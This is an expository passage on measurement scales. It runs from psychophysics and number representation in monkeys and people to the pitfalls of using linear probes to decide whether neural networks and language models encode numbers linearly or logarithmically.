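The exponents also depend on which physical quantity the experimenter uses to measure the stimulus. The loudness exponent of 0.60 is for sound pressure. Sound energy grows with the square of pressure, so the same judgements give an exponent of 0.30 when plotted against energy.

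Stevens treated these estimates as a ratio scale, but asking people for ratios does not guarantee that their numbers behave like ratios. If they do, making a tone twice as loud and then making the result three times as loud should produce the same tone as making the original six times as loud. Narens (2006) points out that the method implicitly relied on structural assumptions like this one, which could conflict with the data. He and Duncan Luce later stated these assumptions as axioms and, with colleagues, tested the most important ones.

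Narens also discusses the psychologist Warren Torgerson's conjecture that people perceive only one relation between two intensities, and report it as a ratio or a difference depending on the instructions. If Torgerson was right, treating the reports as differences gives a scale that is the logarithm of the one obtained by treating them as ratios. Researchers could not tell from the judgements alone which scale is correct.

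### Category ratings and magnitude estimates

In a category rating task, people place each stimulus in one of a few ordered categories, such as seven steps from "very light" to "very heavy". If equal steps on both the category scale and the magnitude estimation scale matched equal steps of sensation, plotting one against the other would give a straight line. Stevens and Eugene Galanter made this comparison in 1957 for a dozen perceptual attributes. The plot was curved for attributes that describe how much, such as loudness and heaviness, with category ratings rising quickly for weak stimuli and flattening out for strong ones. Stevens thought the relation could be linear for attributes that describe what kind or where, such as pitch and position.

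Magnitude estimates and category ratings can differ widely, as an idealised case shows. With an exponent of 0.6, the magnitude estimates for four tones with sound pressures of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are about 1, 4, 16 and 63. If category ratings followed Fechner's logarithm exactly, they could be 1, 3, 5 and 7. The steps between the ratings are equal, but the last step between the estimates is about 16 times the first. Real category ratings usually curve less than a logarithm.

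Harm ratings from 1 to 4 and star ratings are category ratings, so this result applies to probing. If the researchers had asked how many times more harmful one text is than another, the ratings might have had the same order but very different spacing.

### Ratings change with the other stimuli in the set

A category rating also depends on what else the rater has seen. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, from 1965, describes the rating as a compromise:

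J = w·R + (1 − w)·F

R is the stimulus's position between the lowest and highest stimuli in the set, from 0 to 1. F is the share of the other stimuli that are lower. The weight w sets the balance between R and F, and J is the rating, also from 0 to 1.

Suppose that w is 1/2 and two groups rate stimuli on a scale from 1 to 7. The first group sees 0, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100, and the second sees 0, 50, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The stimulus 50 is halfway up the range in both sets, so R is 0.5. Four of the other five stimuli are below 50 in the first set, but only one is in the second, so F is 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. J is then 0.65 and 0.35, which gives ratings of 4.9 and 3.1 for the same stimulus. Adding a stimulus of 200 to either set would lower the rating of 50 by stretching the range.

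Psychologists have found these effects for lifted weights, numbers of dots, the sizes of squares, the sweetness of lemonade and the pleasantness of facial expressions. They occur even with written numerals, whose values are known exactly. When people rated the size of numerals drawn from nine different distributions, their ratings shifted substantially with the distribution, as the theory predicts. After the researchers allowed for context, perceived size was a nearly linear function of the numeral's value, with slight flattening at the top.

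Changes in how people use categories cannot explain the whole effect of context on their judgements. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes an experiment in which people judged the similarity of colours without putting them in categories. Perceived similarity differed between a condition in which two colour categories supplied equal numbers of stimuli and one in which a single category supplied 90%.

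When a probe is trained on human ratings, its targets therefore depend on which other texts are in the dataset. Range-frequency theory predicts that raters will spread mild texts over more of the scale when most of the collection is mild than when most of it is severe. The same text can then have different targets in two datasets, even with the same raters and instructions.

### Why discrimination cannot separate scale from noise

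Fechner's rivals could also explain Weber's law by changing the assumption about noise. If each stimulus produces an internal response that varies from trial to trial, how easily someone can tell two stimuli apart depends on d, the difference between the average responses divided by their standard deviation.

On a logarithmic scale with constant noise, the average response is ln I and the spread is σ for every stimulus. Then

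d = [ln(I + ΔI) − ln I] / σ = ln(1 + ΔI/I) / σ ≈ ΔI / (σI)

because ln(1 + x) is close to x when x is small. On a linear scale with proportional noise, the average response is I itself, and the spread is σI, so it grows with the stimulus. Then

d ≈ ΔI / (σI)

The two models predict nearly the same discriminability. In the log model, large stimuli are hard to tell apart because their responses lie close together. In the linear model, the responses are evenly spaced, but their distributions widen with magnitude and overlap. With σ = 0.15, the log model gives d = 0.635 for 10 against 11, and the linear model gives 0.634 if the two variances are averaged. Each model gives the same value for 100 against 110 as for 10 against 11. For 10 against 20, the models give 4.6 and 4.2, but people would make almost no errors in either case.

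The agreement becomes exact if the noise in the linear model has the shape produced by raising e to the power of each log-scale response. This transformation puts the responses on a linear scale, where their spread grows in proportion to the stimulus. It also preserves order, so whichever stimulus produced the larger response before still does. An experiment in which people only judge which of two stimuli is greater therefore can't distinguish the two models.

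*Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) explains this more generally using Fisher information, which measures how precisely a response identifies the stimulus. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with a variance of 1 everywhere, Fisher information is the squared slope of the response curve, so a steeper curve makes nearby stimuli easier to distinguish. But discrimination data reveal only the slope relative to the noise, so a steep curve with a lot of noise can produce the same discrimination performance as a shallow curve with little noise.

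Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, used this ambiguity to reconcile Weber's law with Stevens's power law. If the average response follows a power law and the noise grows in proportion to it, the slope of the average response is βI^(β−1) and the spread of the noise is σI^β. Their ratio is β/(σI), which gives Weber's law for any exponent. To find the scale and the noise separately, they assumed that intensity ratings reflect the average response, while discrimination reflects both the average and the noise. With a more general form of noise, their framework predicted ratings accurately across several senses. This improves on using discrimination alone, but it depends on the ratings faithfully reflecting the average response, and range-frequency effects make that doubtful for any single set of ratings.

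Noise may not explain thresholds. Saddler, Dau and McDermott (2026), in *Perceptual sensitivity is explained by optimization for ecological tasks*, trained a computational model to locate and recognise everyday sounds. They fitted linear classifiers to its learned representations and derived 1,632 discrimination thresholds, which closely matched those of human listeners. They attribute the thresholds to how easily a linear classifier can separate the sounds, not to intrinsic neural noise. If that is correct, σ in the formulas above summarises the whole arrangement of the responses.

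### Number neurons in monkeys

Recordings from neurons show the shape of the responses, which pairwise discrimination does not reveal. Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, trained two rhesus monkeys to compare numbers of dots. A monkey saw a sample display for 0.8 seconds, waited one second and then saw a test display. It had to release a lever if both displays had the same number of dots. The experiment used new images in every session and control displays that equated total area or varied density and shape, so the monkeys could not rely on appearance.

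Nieder and Miller recorded from 352 neurons in the prefrontal cortex. Of these, 131 were tuned to number while the sample was visible, and 111 were tuned during the delay. Each tuned neuron fired most for one number from 1 to 5 and less for numbers further away. For each preferred number, they averaged the responses of the tuned neurons and plotted the resulting curve on four scales. They fitted a Gaussian, which is symmetric, to every curve and computed r² for each fit. They analyzed the monkeys' choices the same way, using samples of 2 to 6 dots.

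| Scale | Monkeys' choices | Neurons, sample visible | Neurons, delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Square root | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Power of 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Logarithmic | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

On the linear scale, the curves had a longer tail towards higher numbers and were wider for larger preferred numbers. On the logarithmic scale, they were more symmetric and their width was roughly constant.

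The study supports some kind of compression much more strongly than it supports a logarithm. All three compressed scales fitted better than the linear one, but the logarithm and the 0.33 power fitted the monkeys' choices equally well and differed by only 0.03 in their fit to the neurons. Over the numbers 1 to 5, the logarithm and the cube root have a correlation of 0.997. Nieder and Miller describe the differences in fit as significant and consistent but small, since a symmetric curve can fit a slightly skewed one well. They also note that nobody knew whether a Gaussian was the right shape. If the true tuning curves were skewed, the scale that made them most symmetric would be the wrong one.

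Other neurons encode number without preferring any particular value. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found neurons in another region whose activity varied in a graded way with the number of items, from 2 to 32. Their response curves have no peak, so a researcher cannot choose a scale by testing whether the peak is symmetric. Roitman and colleagues suggest that these neurons may supply the input to the tuned neurons.

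### The number line in the Amazon

*Log or Linear?* (Dehaene, Izard and colleagues, 2008), the best-known study of the human number scale, tested 33 adults and children of the Munduruku, an Indigenous people of the Amazon with few number words and little access to schools. Each participant saw a line on a screen with one dot at the left end and ten dots at the right. The researchers then presented other numbers as dots, tones, Munduruku words or Portuguese words, and the participant pointed to where each belonged on the line. A second version ran from 10 to 100 dots. The only training was two trials showing what belonged at the ends, so it gave participants no hint about how to space the numbers in between.

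The average placements rose with the number in every format, and straight lines fitted them well, with r² between 0.91 and 0.93. This high linear r² is not evidence against a logarithmic scale, because placing the numbers 1 to 10 at exactly logarithmic positions would also produce a linear r² of 0.91. Adding a logarithmic term significantly improved the fit in every format, though only marginally for Portuguese words. The Munduruku also treated 3 or 4 as the middle of the line, where even spacing would put 5 or 6.

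American adults placed English and Spanish number words linearly, along with sets of up to ten dots, which they could count. Their placements were partly logarithmic for 10 to 100 dots and for sequences of tones. The Munduruku with the most schooling placed Portuguese number words linearly, but they placed Munduruku words and dots for the same numbers logarithmically.

Dehaene and colleagues concluded that humans share a logarithmic intuition of number and that education adds a linear one. But whether everyone readily places numbers along a line is open to dispute. *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group* reports on a community in Papua New Guinea where unschooled adults mainly used the two ends of the line. The paper also notes that counting on fingers puts numbers in order without spacing them equally, since the gap between thumb and index finger is wider than the gap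 between index and middle fingers. People can therefore link numbers to space in a purely ordinal way.

### Two objections to the logarithmic reading

In a 2009 comment, Jessica Cantlon and colleagues argued that logarithmic placements could come from a linear internal scale with proportional noise. If people place a number by its similarity to the two ends, and the noise makes similarity depend on ratios, the placements will be compressed even though the internal scale is not. The same ambiguity between scale and noise therefore affects this task, which was meant to reveal the scale directly.

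Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2009), in *Response to Comment on "Log or Linear?"*, replied that this account needs two internal measures, one of similarity and one of distance. They argued that it does not explain why only the distance measure should fail to guide where people point, or why educated Munduruku changed their spacing only for Portuguese words. They added that, if noise is Gaussian, the two models predict different response distributions. A logarithmic scale should produce a longer tail towards high numbers when responses are plotted on a linear scale, while a linear scale should produce a longer tail towards low numbers when responses are plotted on a logarithmic scale. They cited Nieder and Miller's neurons as support for the first pattern. That counts against a linear scale with Gaussian noise, but not against one with skewed noise.

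Hilary Barth and Annie Paladino raised a different problem in 2011, using data from children. A line with marked ends invites people to judge a proportion, such as how much of 100 the number 10 takes up. Slusser, Santiago and Barth (2013), in *Developmental change in numerical estimation*, set out the model. If perceived magnitude follows a power law, the placement of x on a line from 0 to 100, as a share of its length, is

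y = x^β / [x^β + (100 − x)^β]

With β = 0.5, 10 goes a quarter of the way along the line, 50 goes in the middle and 90 goes three quarters of the way. Small numbers land too high, as on a logarithmic scale, and large numbers land too low. With β = 0.8, 10 goes to 14.7. If people also use the midpoint as a reference and apply the same rule within each half, it goes to 12.4. Adding a reference point brings the placements closer to a straight line, even though the internal scale is equally compressed. An apparent shift from logarithmic to linear may therefore reflect a better strategy rather than a new representation of number.

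The available data had made this hard to notice. Slusser and colleagues observe that most earlier studies tested many small numbers and few large ones, because they aimed to distinguish a logarithmic curve from a straight line. They had few data points near the top of the range, where the proportion model predicts a distinctive pattern of underestimates. In *A sense of proportion*, Barth, Slusser and colleagues compared how well the models predicted observations from Barth and Paladino's data that were left out of the fitting. The table gives the mean squared errors, where lower is better.

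| Model | 5-year-olds | 7-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 34.4 | 236.5 |
| Linear | 51.3 | 15.5 |
| Power law, ignoring the upper end | 26.4 | 118.9 |
| Proportion, using both ends | 66.3 | 19.5 |
| Proportion, using both ends and the midpoint | 210.9 | 13.6 |

The logarithm was not the best model at either age. The 7-year-olds' results are weaker evidence that children judge proportions than they may seem, since the best proportion model beat a straight line by only 13.6 to 15.5. An earlier comparison by John Opfer, Robert Siegler and Christopher Young had favoured a shift from logarithmic to linear, but they used different data and scored errors as percentages of the true value. Which model fit best therefore depended partly on how errors were scaled. On the percentage measure, answering 4 for 3 is a 33% error and answering 91 for 90 is a 1% error, although both answers are off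 by one.

The proportion account does not easily explain the Munduruku results. It predicts that people who use both ends of the line will place the middle of the number range at the middle of the line, but the Munduruku put 3 or 4 there. The account could explain this only if they neglected the upper end, as Barth and colleagues suggest very young children may do.

### Agreement between methods

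The dispute over children's number lines has continued. *Varieties of Number-Line Estimation* compared eight versions of the task and found that a mixture of logarithmic and linear spacing fitted 88.84% of participants better than the competing models. The weight on the logarithm in one version predicted the weight in the other seven, and also predicted arithmetic skill. This is evidence that people carry a stable tendency from task to task, which a good fit in a single version would not have shown. Cohen and Quinlan nevertheless argue, in *The log-linear response function of the bounded number-line task*, that the curve people produce on a line with fixed ends is unrelated to how they represent quantity. Consistency across the eight versions cannot fully answer them, because people may bring the same habit to every line.

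Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. People's pointing can reflect a strategy for dividing up a line, but that strategy cannot explain why neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex have lopsided tuning curves on a linear scale. The neural result depends on an assumed noise shape, which has no obvious effect on where a person points. Together, the two results make a reasonable case that humans and monkeys compress the sizes of sets they do not count. Discrimination data add little to that case, because Weber's law can follow from either a linear or a compressed scale. The case for a logarithm in particular is weaker, because a cube root fits the monkey data almost as well and the linear placement of familiar number words shows that one person can use more than one spacing.

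A researcher who wants to claim that a network represents a concept with a particular spacing can use this approach when choosing targets. They could collect both category ratings and ratio judgements of the same texts, then repeat each with a different mix of mild and severe texts. Comparing the results would show which parts of the spacing come from the procedure.

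## Why a good linear fit does not identify the scale

A linear probe can predict a number well from activations that encode only its logarithm. Suppose a single direction in an artificial layer encodes ln n, the natural logarithm of the number n, without noise, and nothing else in the layer depends on n. If a researcher trains a linear probe to predict n itself from this layer, the R² depends heavily on which numbers the researcher used.

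### One logarithmic code, three samples

The probe has the form n̂ = w·ln n + b. With one direction, the R² of the best such probe is the squared correlation between n and ln n:

R² = Cov(n, ln n)² / [Var(n) · Var(ln n)]

where Var is the variance and Cov the covariance. The algebra is shortest for numbers spread evenly between 0 and some maximum N. Write x = n/N, so that x runs from 0 to 1. Then ln n = ln x + ln N, and the constant ln N has no effect on a variance or a covariance.

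1. The variance of x is 1/12.
2. The mean of ln x is −1, and its variance is 1.
3. The mean of x·ln x is −1/4, so the covariance is −1/4 − (1/2)(−1) = 1/4.
4. R² = (1/4)² / (1/12) = 3/4.

If the range starts above 0, the integrals are longer but the steps are the same. The table treats n as continuous. "Log-uniform" means ln n is spread evenly, so 1–10, 10–100 and 100–1,000 each account for a third of the numbers.

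| Numbers used | Var(n) | Var(ln n) | Cov(n, ln n) | R² | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 100–200 | 833 | 0.039 | 5.69 | 0.992 | 145·ln n − 576 |
| Uniform, 1–1,000 | 83,167 | 0.952 | 246.8 | 0.769 | 259·ln n − 1,032 |
| Log-uniform, 1–1,000 | 51,467 | 3.976 | 355.9 | 0.619 | 89·ln n − 164 |

All three rows describe the same layer, and the probe orders the numbers perfectly in each. But the first row looks like strong evidence for a linear code, while the last looks like a mediocre fit.

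For evenly spread numbers, R² depends only on the ratio of the largest to the smallest, because multiplying every number by a constant only adds a constant to every logarithm. R² is 0.992 for any range whose top is twice its bottom, whether it runs from 100 to 200 or from one million to two million, and 0.93 for a tenfold range. How the numbers are distributed within the range also matters. Nine in ten numbers in the uniform sample from 1 to 1,000 are above 100, where the logarithm bends less, while two thirds of the log-uniform sample are below 100. The best probe for the log-uniform sample adds 206 for every tenfold increase, so it predicts 42 for 10, 248 for 100 and 454 for 1,000.

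*Models as Approximations I* (2014) shows that, in least-squares regression generally, the fitted slope depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true relation is non-linear. It also notes that a wrong line is more likely to appear to fit when the inputs cover a narrow range. In the table, the slope changes from 145 to 259 to 89, whereas a probe trained on ln n would have a slope of 1 and a constant of 0 in all three samples.

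An easy check, then, is to apply a probe outside its training range. The probe from the first row predicts 429 for the number 1,000, and its R² over the uniform sample from 1 to 1,000 is only 0.06. In a real layer with thousands of correlated entries, the weights can change between samples for reasons unrelated to curvature, so comparing predictions is safer than comparing weights.

Changing the data can also lower R² by removing information. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, then probed for the logarithm of the studies' total precision. On test data where sampling error mattered more than real differences between studies, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. Garg compared these scores with a floor and a ceiling. The floor was the best R² available from a few simple inputs, and the ceiling was the best available from the whole input. The ceiling also fell, from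 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still covered about four fifths of the distance from floor to ceiling. Garg concluded that the data had become less informative but the representation had not degraded. Comparing R² with a ceiling would not help with the logarithmic code. The input there determines n exactly, so the ceiling is 1 in every row, and the whole shortfall comes from fitting a straight line to a curve.

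### Two features that trade places

We now add a second direction, which carries n itself plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. The table gives the R² of each direction alone for each target.

| Numbers used | Target n: ln n direction | Target n: n direction | Target ln n: ln n direction | Target ln n: n direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 100–200 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Uniform, 1–1,000 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
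| Log-uniform, 1–1,000 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Over the wide ranges, which direction ranks first depends on the target. Over the narrow range, the logarithmic direction ranks first even when the target is n, because noise of 10 lowers R² more there than curvature does. A researcher who ranks thousands of neurons by R² to find "the number neuron" can therefore pick a different neuron after changing the target or the range, even though the network is unchanged. A rank correlation would put the noise-free direction first in every row, so it is a sensible way to find the feature that orders numbers most reliably, but it does not measure spacing.

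### Comparing a fit to n with a fit to ln n

Some published probes of number size are trained to predict n and others to predict ln n, but the target with the higher R² is not necessarily the scale of the representation. The two R² values are shares of different variances, and the logarithmic scale gives an error of a given size more weight when the number is small. Massey University's *Chapter2 Transformations* attributes such differences in weighting to the scale on which each equation assumes constant error variance.

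The same predictions can have a different R² on each scale. Suppose a probe's answers for numbers spread evenly from 1 to 1,000 are always off by a factor of 1.2, too high half the time and too low the other half. Their R² is 0.97 on ln n and 0.86 on n. *Transformations and R^2* (Scott and Wild, 1991) describes a real case in which two regression models were identical for all practical purposes but had very different R² values on the transformed scales.

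One remedy is to convert both sets of predictions to the same scale. According to *Transformations, regression geometry and R2*, most R² statistics proposed for comparing transformations do this by using fitted values after undoing the transformation. In the noise-free example, raising e to the power of the log-trained probe's predictions recovers n exactly, which is better than the R² of 0.77 for the probe trained directly on n. With noisy data, though, the comparison favours the probe that was trained on the common scale. Some predictions also can't be converted, such as the direct probe's prediction of about −1,032 for the number 1, because a negative number has no logarithm.

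Comparing likelihoods avoids having to choose a common scale for the errors. Each probe is treated as a statistical model whose errors have a bell-shaped distribution with constant spread, on n for one model and on ln n for the other. Each model then assigns a probability density to the observed numbers. The logarithmic model's density is per unit of ln n, and near the number n one unit of ln n corresponds to n units of n, so multiplying by the Jacobian, 1/n, converts it to a density per unit of n.

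The same correction exists for the Box–Cox family, (n^λ − 1)/λ, which includes the logarithm as the limit when λ approaches 0. *Bayesian transformation family selection* (2013) gives its Jacobian as the product of n^(λ−1) over all the examples. For the logarithm this is the product of 1/n, and if each model's spread is fitted to the data, the comparison becomes simple. The logarithmic model has the higher likelihood when

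s_log × G < s_raw

Here s_log and s_raw are the standard deviations of the two probes' errors, each on its own scale, and G is the geometric mean of the numbers. *Dimensional Analysis in Statistical Modelling* (2020) points out that a Box–Cox transformation changes a measurement's units as well as its value. Multiplying s_log by G converts it back to units of n.

The correction can reverse the result. For numbers spread evenly from 1 to 1,000, G is about 370. Suppose the probe for ln n has errors of 0.182 and the probe for n has errors of 60. Their R² values are 0.965 and 0.957, so the logarithm seems to fit slightly better. But multiplying 0.182 by G gives about 67, which is more than 60, so the likelihood is higher for n.

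As with Weber's law, however, the likelihood depends on both the scale and the assumed noise. The logarithmic model may have the higher likelihood even when a layer represents n linearly, if the noise grows in proportion to n.

A researcher can also reverse the regression and predict the activation, first from n and then from ln n. Both fits then have the same response variable, so their errors are in the same units and no Jacobian is necessary. Reversing the regression leaves R² unchanged for a single direction, because squared correlation is symmetric, but the forward and reverse fits can give very different results with thousands of directions. The transformation can also be estimated instead of fixed. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) does this by fitting a smooth map from concept values into activation space.

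### When n and ln n are both decodable

A large layer can make both n and ln n linearly decodable. Suppose separate directions carry ln n, (ln n)² and (ln n)³. For numbers spread evenly from 0 to some maximum, the best linear probe for n reaches an R² of 0.75 with the first direction, 0.94 with the first two and 0.98 with all three. Each added power cuts the unexplained variance to a quarter of its previous value. A probe for ln n has an R² of 1 in all three cases. The layer would pass the usual test for linearly encoding n as well as ln n, although these directions carry only powers of ln n.

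A network can have these extra directions without learning them. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, ran a simulation with two known quantities, each between −1 and 1. They passed the pair through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small network whose width they varied from 4 to 1,024. They trained some networks to output the two quantities and left others with random weights. By a width of about 100, a linear probe on the untrained network had an R² near 1, as high as on the trained one.

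It is a known theorem that a linear probe on enough random features can approximate any sufficiently smooth function of the input. Both n and ln n are smooth over a range that stays away from zero, so a good linear fit to one does not rule out a good fit to the other. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a language model, which receives numbers as tokens and not as a smooth quantity. But once some layer encodes ln n, wide non-linear layers after it could make n decodable as a by-product.

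Kutluozen and colleagues describe two arrangements that a good probe score cannot distinguish. In the first, which they call a linear world model, the activations are approximately a linear function of the known quantities plus a constant, with little variance unexplained. In the second, which they call a kernel machine, the quantities are one linear readout from a much larger curved structure. They propose three further measurements.

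**Reverse predictivity** is the share of the activations' variance that a linear function of the quantities explains. In the simulation, it levelled off near 0.2 for untrained networks. At a width of 1,024, it was 0.99 for networks trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and 0.78 for networks trained without it. Both trained versions had a forward R² of 1.000, so a probe can score perfectly even when a linear function of the quantities leaves 22% of the activations' variance unexplained.

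**Spectral concentration** is the share of the leading principal components that is a linear function of the quantities, after rescaling each component to a variance of 1. Networks trained with weight decay scored 1.00, while untrained networks scored 0.31 at a width of 64 and 0.71 at a width of 1,024. The measure therefore separates trained from untrained networks less clearly when the networks are wide.

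**Transfer** is a probe's performance in a condition it was not trained on. In the simulation, the researchers trained the probe on pairs near the centre of the range and tested it on pairs further out. Probes on untrained networks transferred worse than probes on trained networks at small and moderate widths, but almost as well at large widths.

The measurements are more informative for real networks. Kutluozen and colleagues tested DINOv3-B/16, an image model from Meta, on cartoon scenes with 12 known object positions, and compared it with an untrained network of the same architecture. They drew every scene in two visual styles and measured transfer by training a probe on one style and testing it on the other.

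| Measurement | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Transfer between styles (correlation) | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The forward scores alone understate what training added, and they don't show that the 12 positions account for less than a fifth of the trained model's variance. A low share is not a defect in a general-purpose model, which has many other things to represent. In the DINOv3 family, the larger models decoded positions better, even though positions accounted for a smaller share of their variance.

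A high reverse score can also be misleading. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes on a plain background, the untrained DINOv3 network scored 0.61 and the trained one 0.09. The untrained network's activations varied almost entirely along one or two dimensions, and most of that variation was linear in properties such as position and size. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat high scores on their measurements as necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model. Because all three measurements are linear, a quantity that a model encodes faithfully along a curve also scores low.

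Reverse predictivity still depends on how the target is coded. On another set of images, 3D Shapes, the trained DINOv3 network scored 0.56 below the untrained one when the researchers coded cyclic properties as a sine and a cosine and left out categories, but 0.08 above it when they gave every property a single number. In two of six combinations of model and dataset, the difference between the trained and untrained networks changed sign under one of the alternative codings.

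Reverse predictivity can at least show whether n or ln n dominates a layer, but the result depends on how the layer's entries are scaled. Take a layer with two entries, one carrying ln n with a variance of 9 and the other carrying n, rescaled to have a variance of 1. With numbers spread evenly from 1 to 1,000, both targets have a forward R² of 1. In reverse, ln n explains all of the variance in the first entry and 77% in the second, which is 0.98 of the total, while n explains 0.79 of the total. Multiplying the second entry by 10 raises its variance to 100 and swaps the totals, to 0.79 for ln n and 0.98 for n.

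### Recoding the activations

Multiplying an entry by 10 changes either the representation or only its description, depending on which recodings of the activations count as equivalent. This is the question of admissible transformations, applied to the activations instead of the target. Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is incomplete unless it specifies these recodings. They compare three groups, which are sets of transformations that one can combine and undo. In the table, A is any invertible matrix, Q is a rotation or reflection, s is a positive number and t is a constant shift.

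| Equivalent recodings | What they leave well defined |
|---|---|
| Affine: h′ = Ah + t | predictions of an unpenalised linear probe; the number of dimensions the activations span; whether one subspace contains another |
| Similarity: h′ = sQh + t | also angles and cosines between directions; leading principal components; relative distances |
| Isometry: h′ = Qh + t | also norms and distances; the size of an intervention; ridge probes with a fixed penalty |

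As with scale types, allowing more recodings leaves fewer meaningful claims. Reverse predictivity belongs in the second row because it is a ratio of variances summed over all entries, and stretching one entry changes that ratio.

An affine recoding of the activations, h′ = Ah + t, leaves every prediction of a linear probe the same if the probe's weights become w′ = A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A, and its constant becomes b′ = b − w′·t. An offset v between two activations becomes Av, so the cosine between two probes and the cosine between two offsets can change in opposite directions.

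The cosine between a probe for n and a probe for ln n depends on the units of the activations, so it can't show how closely the two codes are related unless the researcher has a reason to fix those units. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. Multiplying the second entry of the activations by 10 changes two offsets with these values to (1, 0) and (1, 10), and their cosine falls to 0.10. The same rescaling changes two probes with these values to (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and their cosine rises to 0.995.

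The choice of units can have a large effect on a ridge probe's R². In experiments by Kutluozen and colleagues, the untrained image networks had 14 to 29 times less total variance than the trained ones, so the same penalty restrained their probes much more. With a fixed penalty, the untrained DINOv3-B/16 had a forward R² of 0.33. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the R² to 0.66, so about half of the apparent failure to decode came from the units.

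Some recodings leave everything the network computes unchanged, which limits researchers' choice of group. In the attention part of a transformer, each token has a query and a key, two lists of numbers whose product q·k determines how much one token draws on another. If the weights change so that one entry of every query is 10 times larger and the matching entry of every key is 10 times smaller, every product stays the same. For example, (1, 2)·(3, 1) and (1, 20)·(3, 0.1) are both 5. Yao and colleagues conclude that cosines, norms and principal components of queries or keys describe one set of weights, not the function that the model computes. The popular rotary method of encoding token positions allows fewer such recodings, but enough remain for the conclusion to hold. The recodings do not affect the residual stream, so they do not rule out claims about angles there.

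Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the model people use. But they ask for evidence that the geometry is stable across training runs before anyone attributes it to more than a single run.

Lee and Kondor justify using the affine group for the last layer by proving that, under mild conditions, two models with identical outputs have final activations that differ only by an affine recoding. They also show that the only probe families that are both limited in size and stable under such recodings are polynomials up to a fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree-one case, and allowing degree two relaxes the assumption about scale. If a single direction carries ln n, a quadratic probe for n could also use (ln n)², which raises R² from 0.75 to 0.94 for numbers spread evenly from 0.

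Affine recoding cannot turn a layer that carries only ln n into one that carries n, because exponentiation is not affine. It therefore doesn't change which functions of n unpenalised linear probes can decode from a layer, or the R² for each on a stated sample. But it can change which of those functions appears to dominate. To claim that one dominates, a paper must restrict the allowed recodings at least to similarities (shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling), which requires a reason to prefer one set of units.

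Distances between activations can provide information about spacing without a target. In a purely logarithmic code, 10 and 20 are further apart than 200 and 300, but in a linear code they are closer together. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) compares two representations by how often they agree on which of two distances is larger. It cites a theorem that, under suitable conditions and with enough points, the order of the distances fixes a representation up to a similarity transformation. This resembles difference measurement, in which comparisons of gaps determine an interval scale. The order of the distances also depends on the units of each entry. In the layer with two entries, 10 and 20 are further apart than 200 and 300, but multiplying the second entry by 10 reverses that order.

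## Linear or logarithmic numbers in language models

Researchers have variously reported that language models encode the size of a number linearly, logarithmically, digit by digit, or as a set of waves. Several of these findings come from the same models, such as Llama and Mistral. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in which numbers the studies used, what they fitted, and how they scored the fit.

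### A linear probe for a logarithm

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave 9,000 addition problems of the form "What is the sum of a and b?" to two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B. In each problem, a and b had the same number of digits, from 2 to 10, with 1,000 problems for each length. At every layer, ridge probes predicted each number from the activation at its last digit.

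The word "linearly" in the title describes the readout, not the scale. Zhu and colleagues explain in their methods section that they probed log₂ x instead of x in all their experiments, because x covered such a wide range that fitting it directly could give erroneous results. They found that log₂ x is linearly decodable, and their graphs show a high R² at every layer. A small neural network with 256 hidden units did no better than the linear probe on the same target, which supports the claim that a weighted sum is enough to read out the logarithm.

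But on these data, a probe can reach a high R² for log₂ x from little more than the number of digits in each number. On a log₁₀ scale, the variance between the nine lengths is 6.67 and the variance within a length is 0.065, so a probe using only length would reach an R² of 0.99. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the predictions did form horizontal bands, one for each length. By layer 10, they followed the true values closely. Zhu and colleagues also found that their probes predicted a and b better than a random number of the same length would, so the activations contain information beyond length.

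They then converted the predictions back from logarithms and found that, at every layer, fewer than 50% were within 1% of the true number. This is compatible with the high R² because the 1% test is far stricter. If the errors are normally distributed on the log scale, an R² of 0.9999 puts only about 13% of predictions within 1%, and getting half of them within 1% takes an R² of about 0.999994. A logarithmic code with a little noise would produce both results.

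Because the numbers span a wide range, the high R² rules out the possibility that a layer's only information about x is a single direction carrying x itself. In that case, a probe for log₂ x would reach an R² of only 0.30 on these numbers. But Zhu and colleagues never trained a probe on x, so their experiment cannot show whether x is also linearly decodable.

### Spacing along a principal component

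AlQuabeh and colleagues looked at spacing more directly. Each of their prompts contained three examples of a number set equal to itself, followed by a new number and an equals sign. They recorded the activation at that last equals sign and kept only the numbers that the model then repeated correctly. The first group of numbers was 1 to 20, and each later group was 40 consecutive numbers around a higher power of ten, such as 81 to 120.

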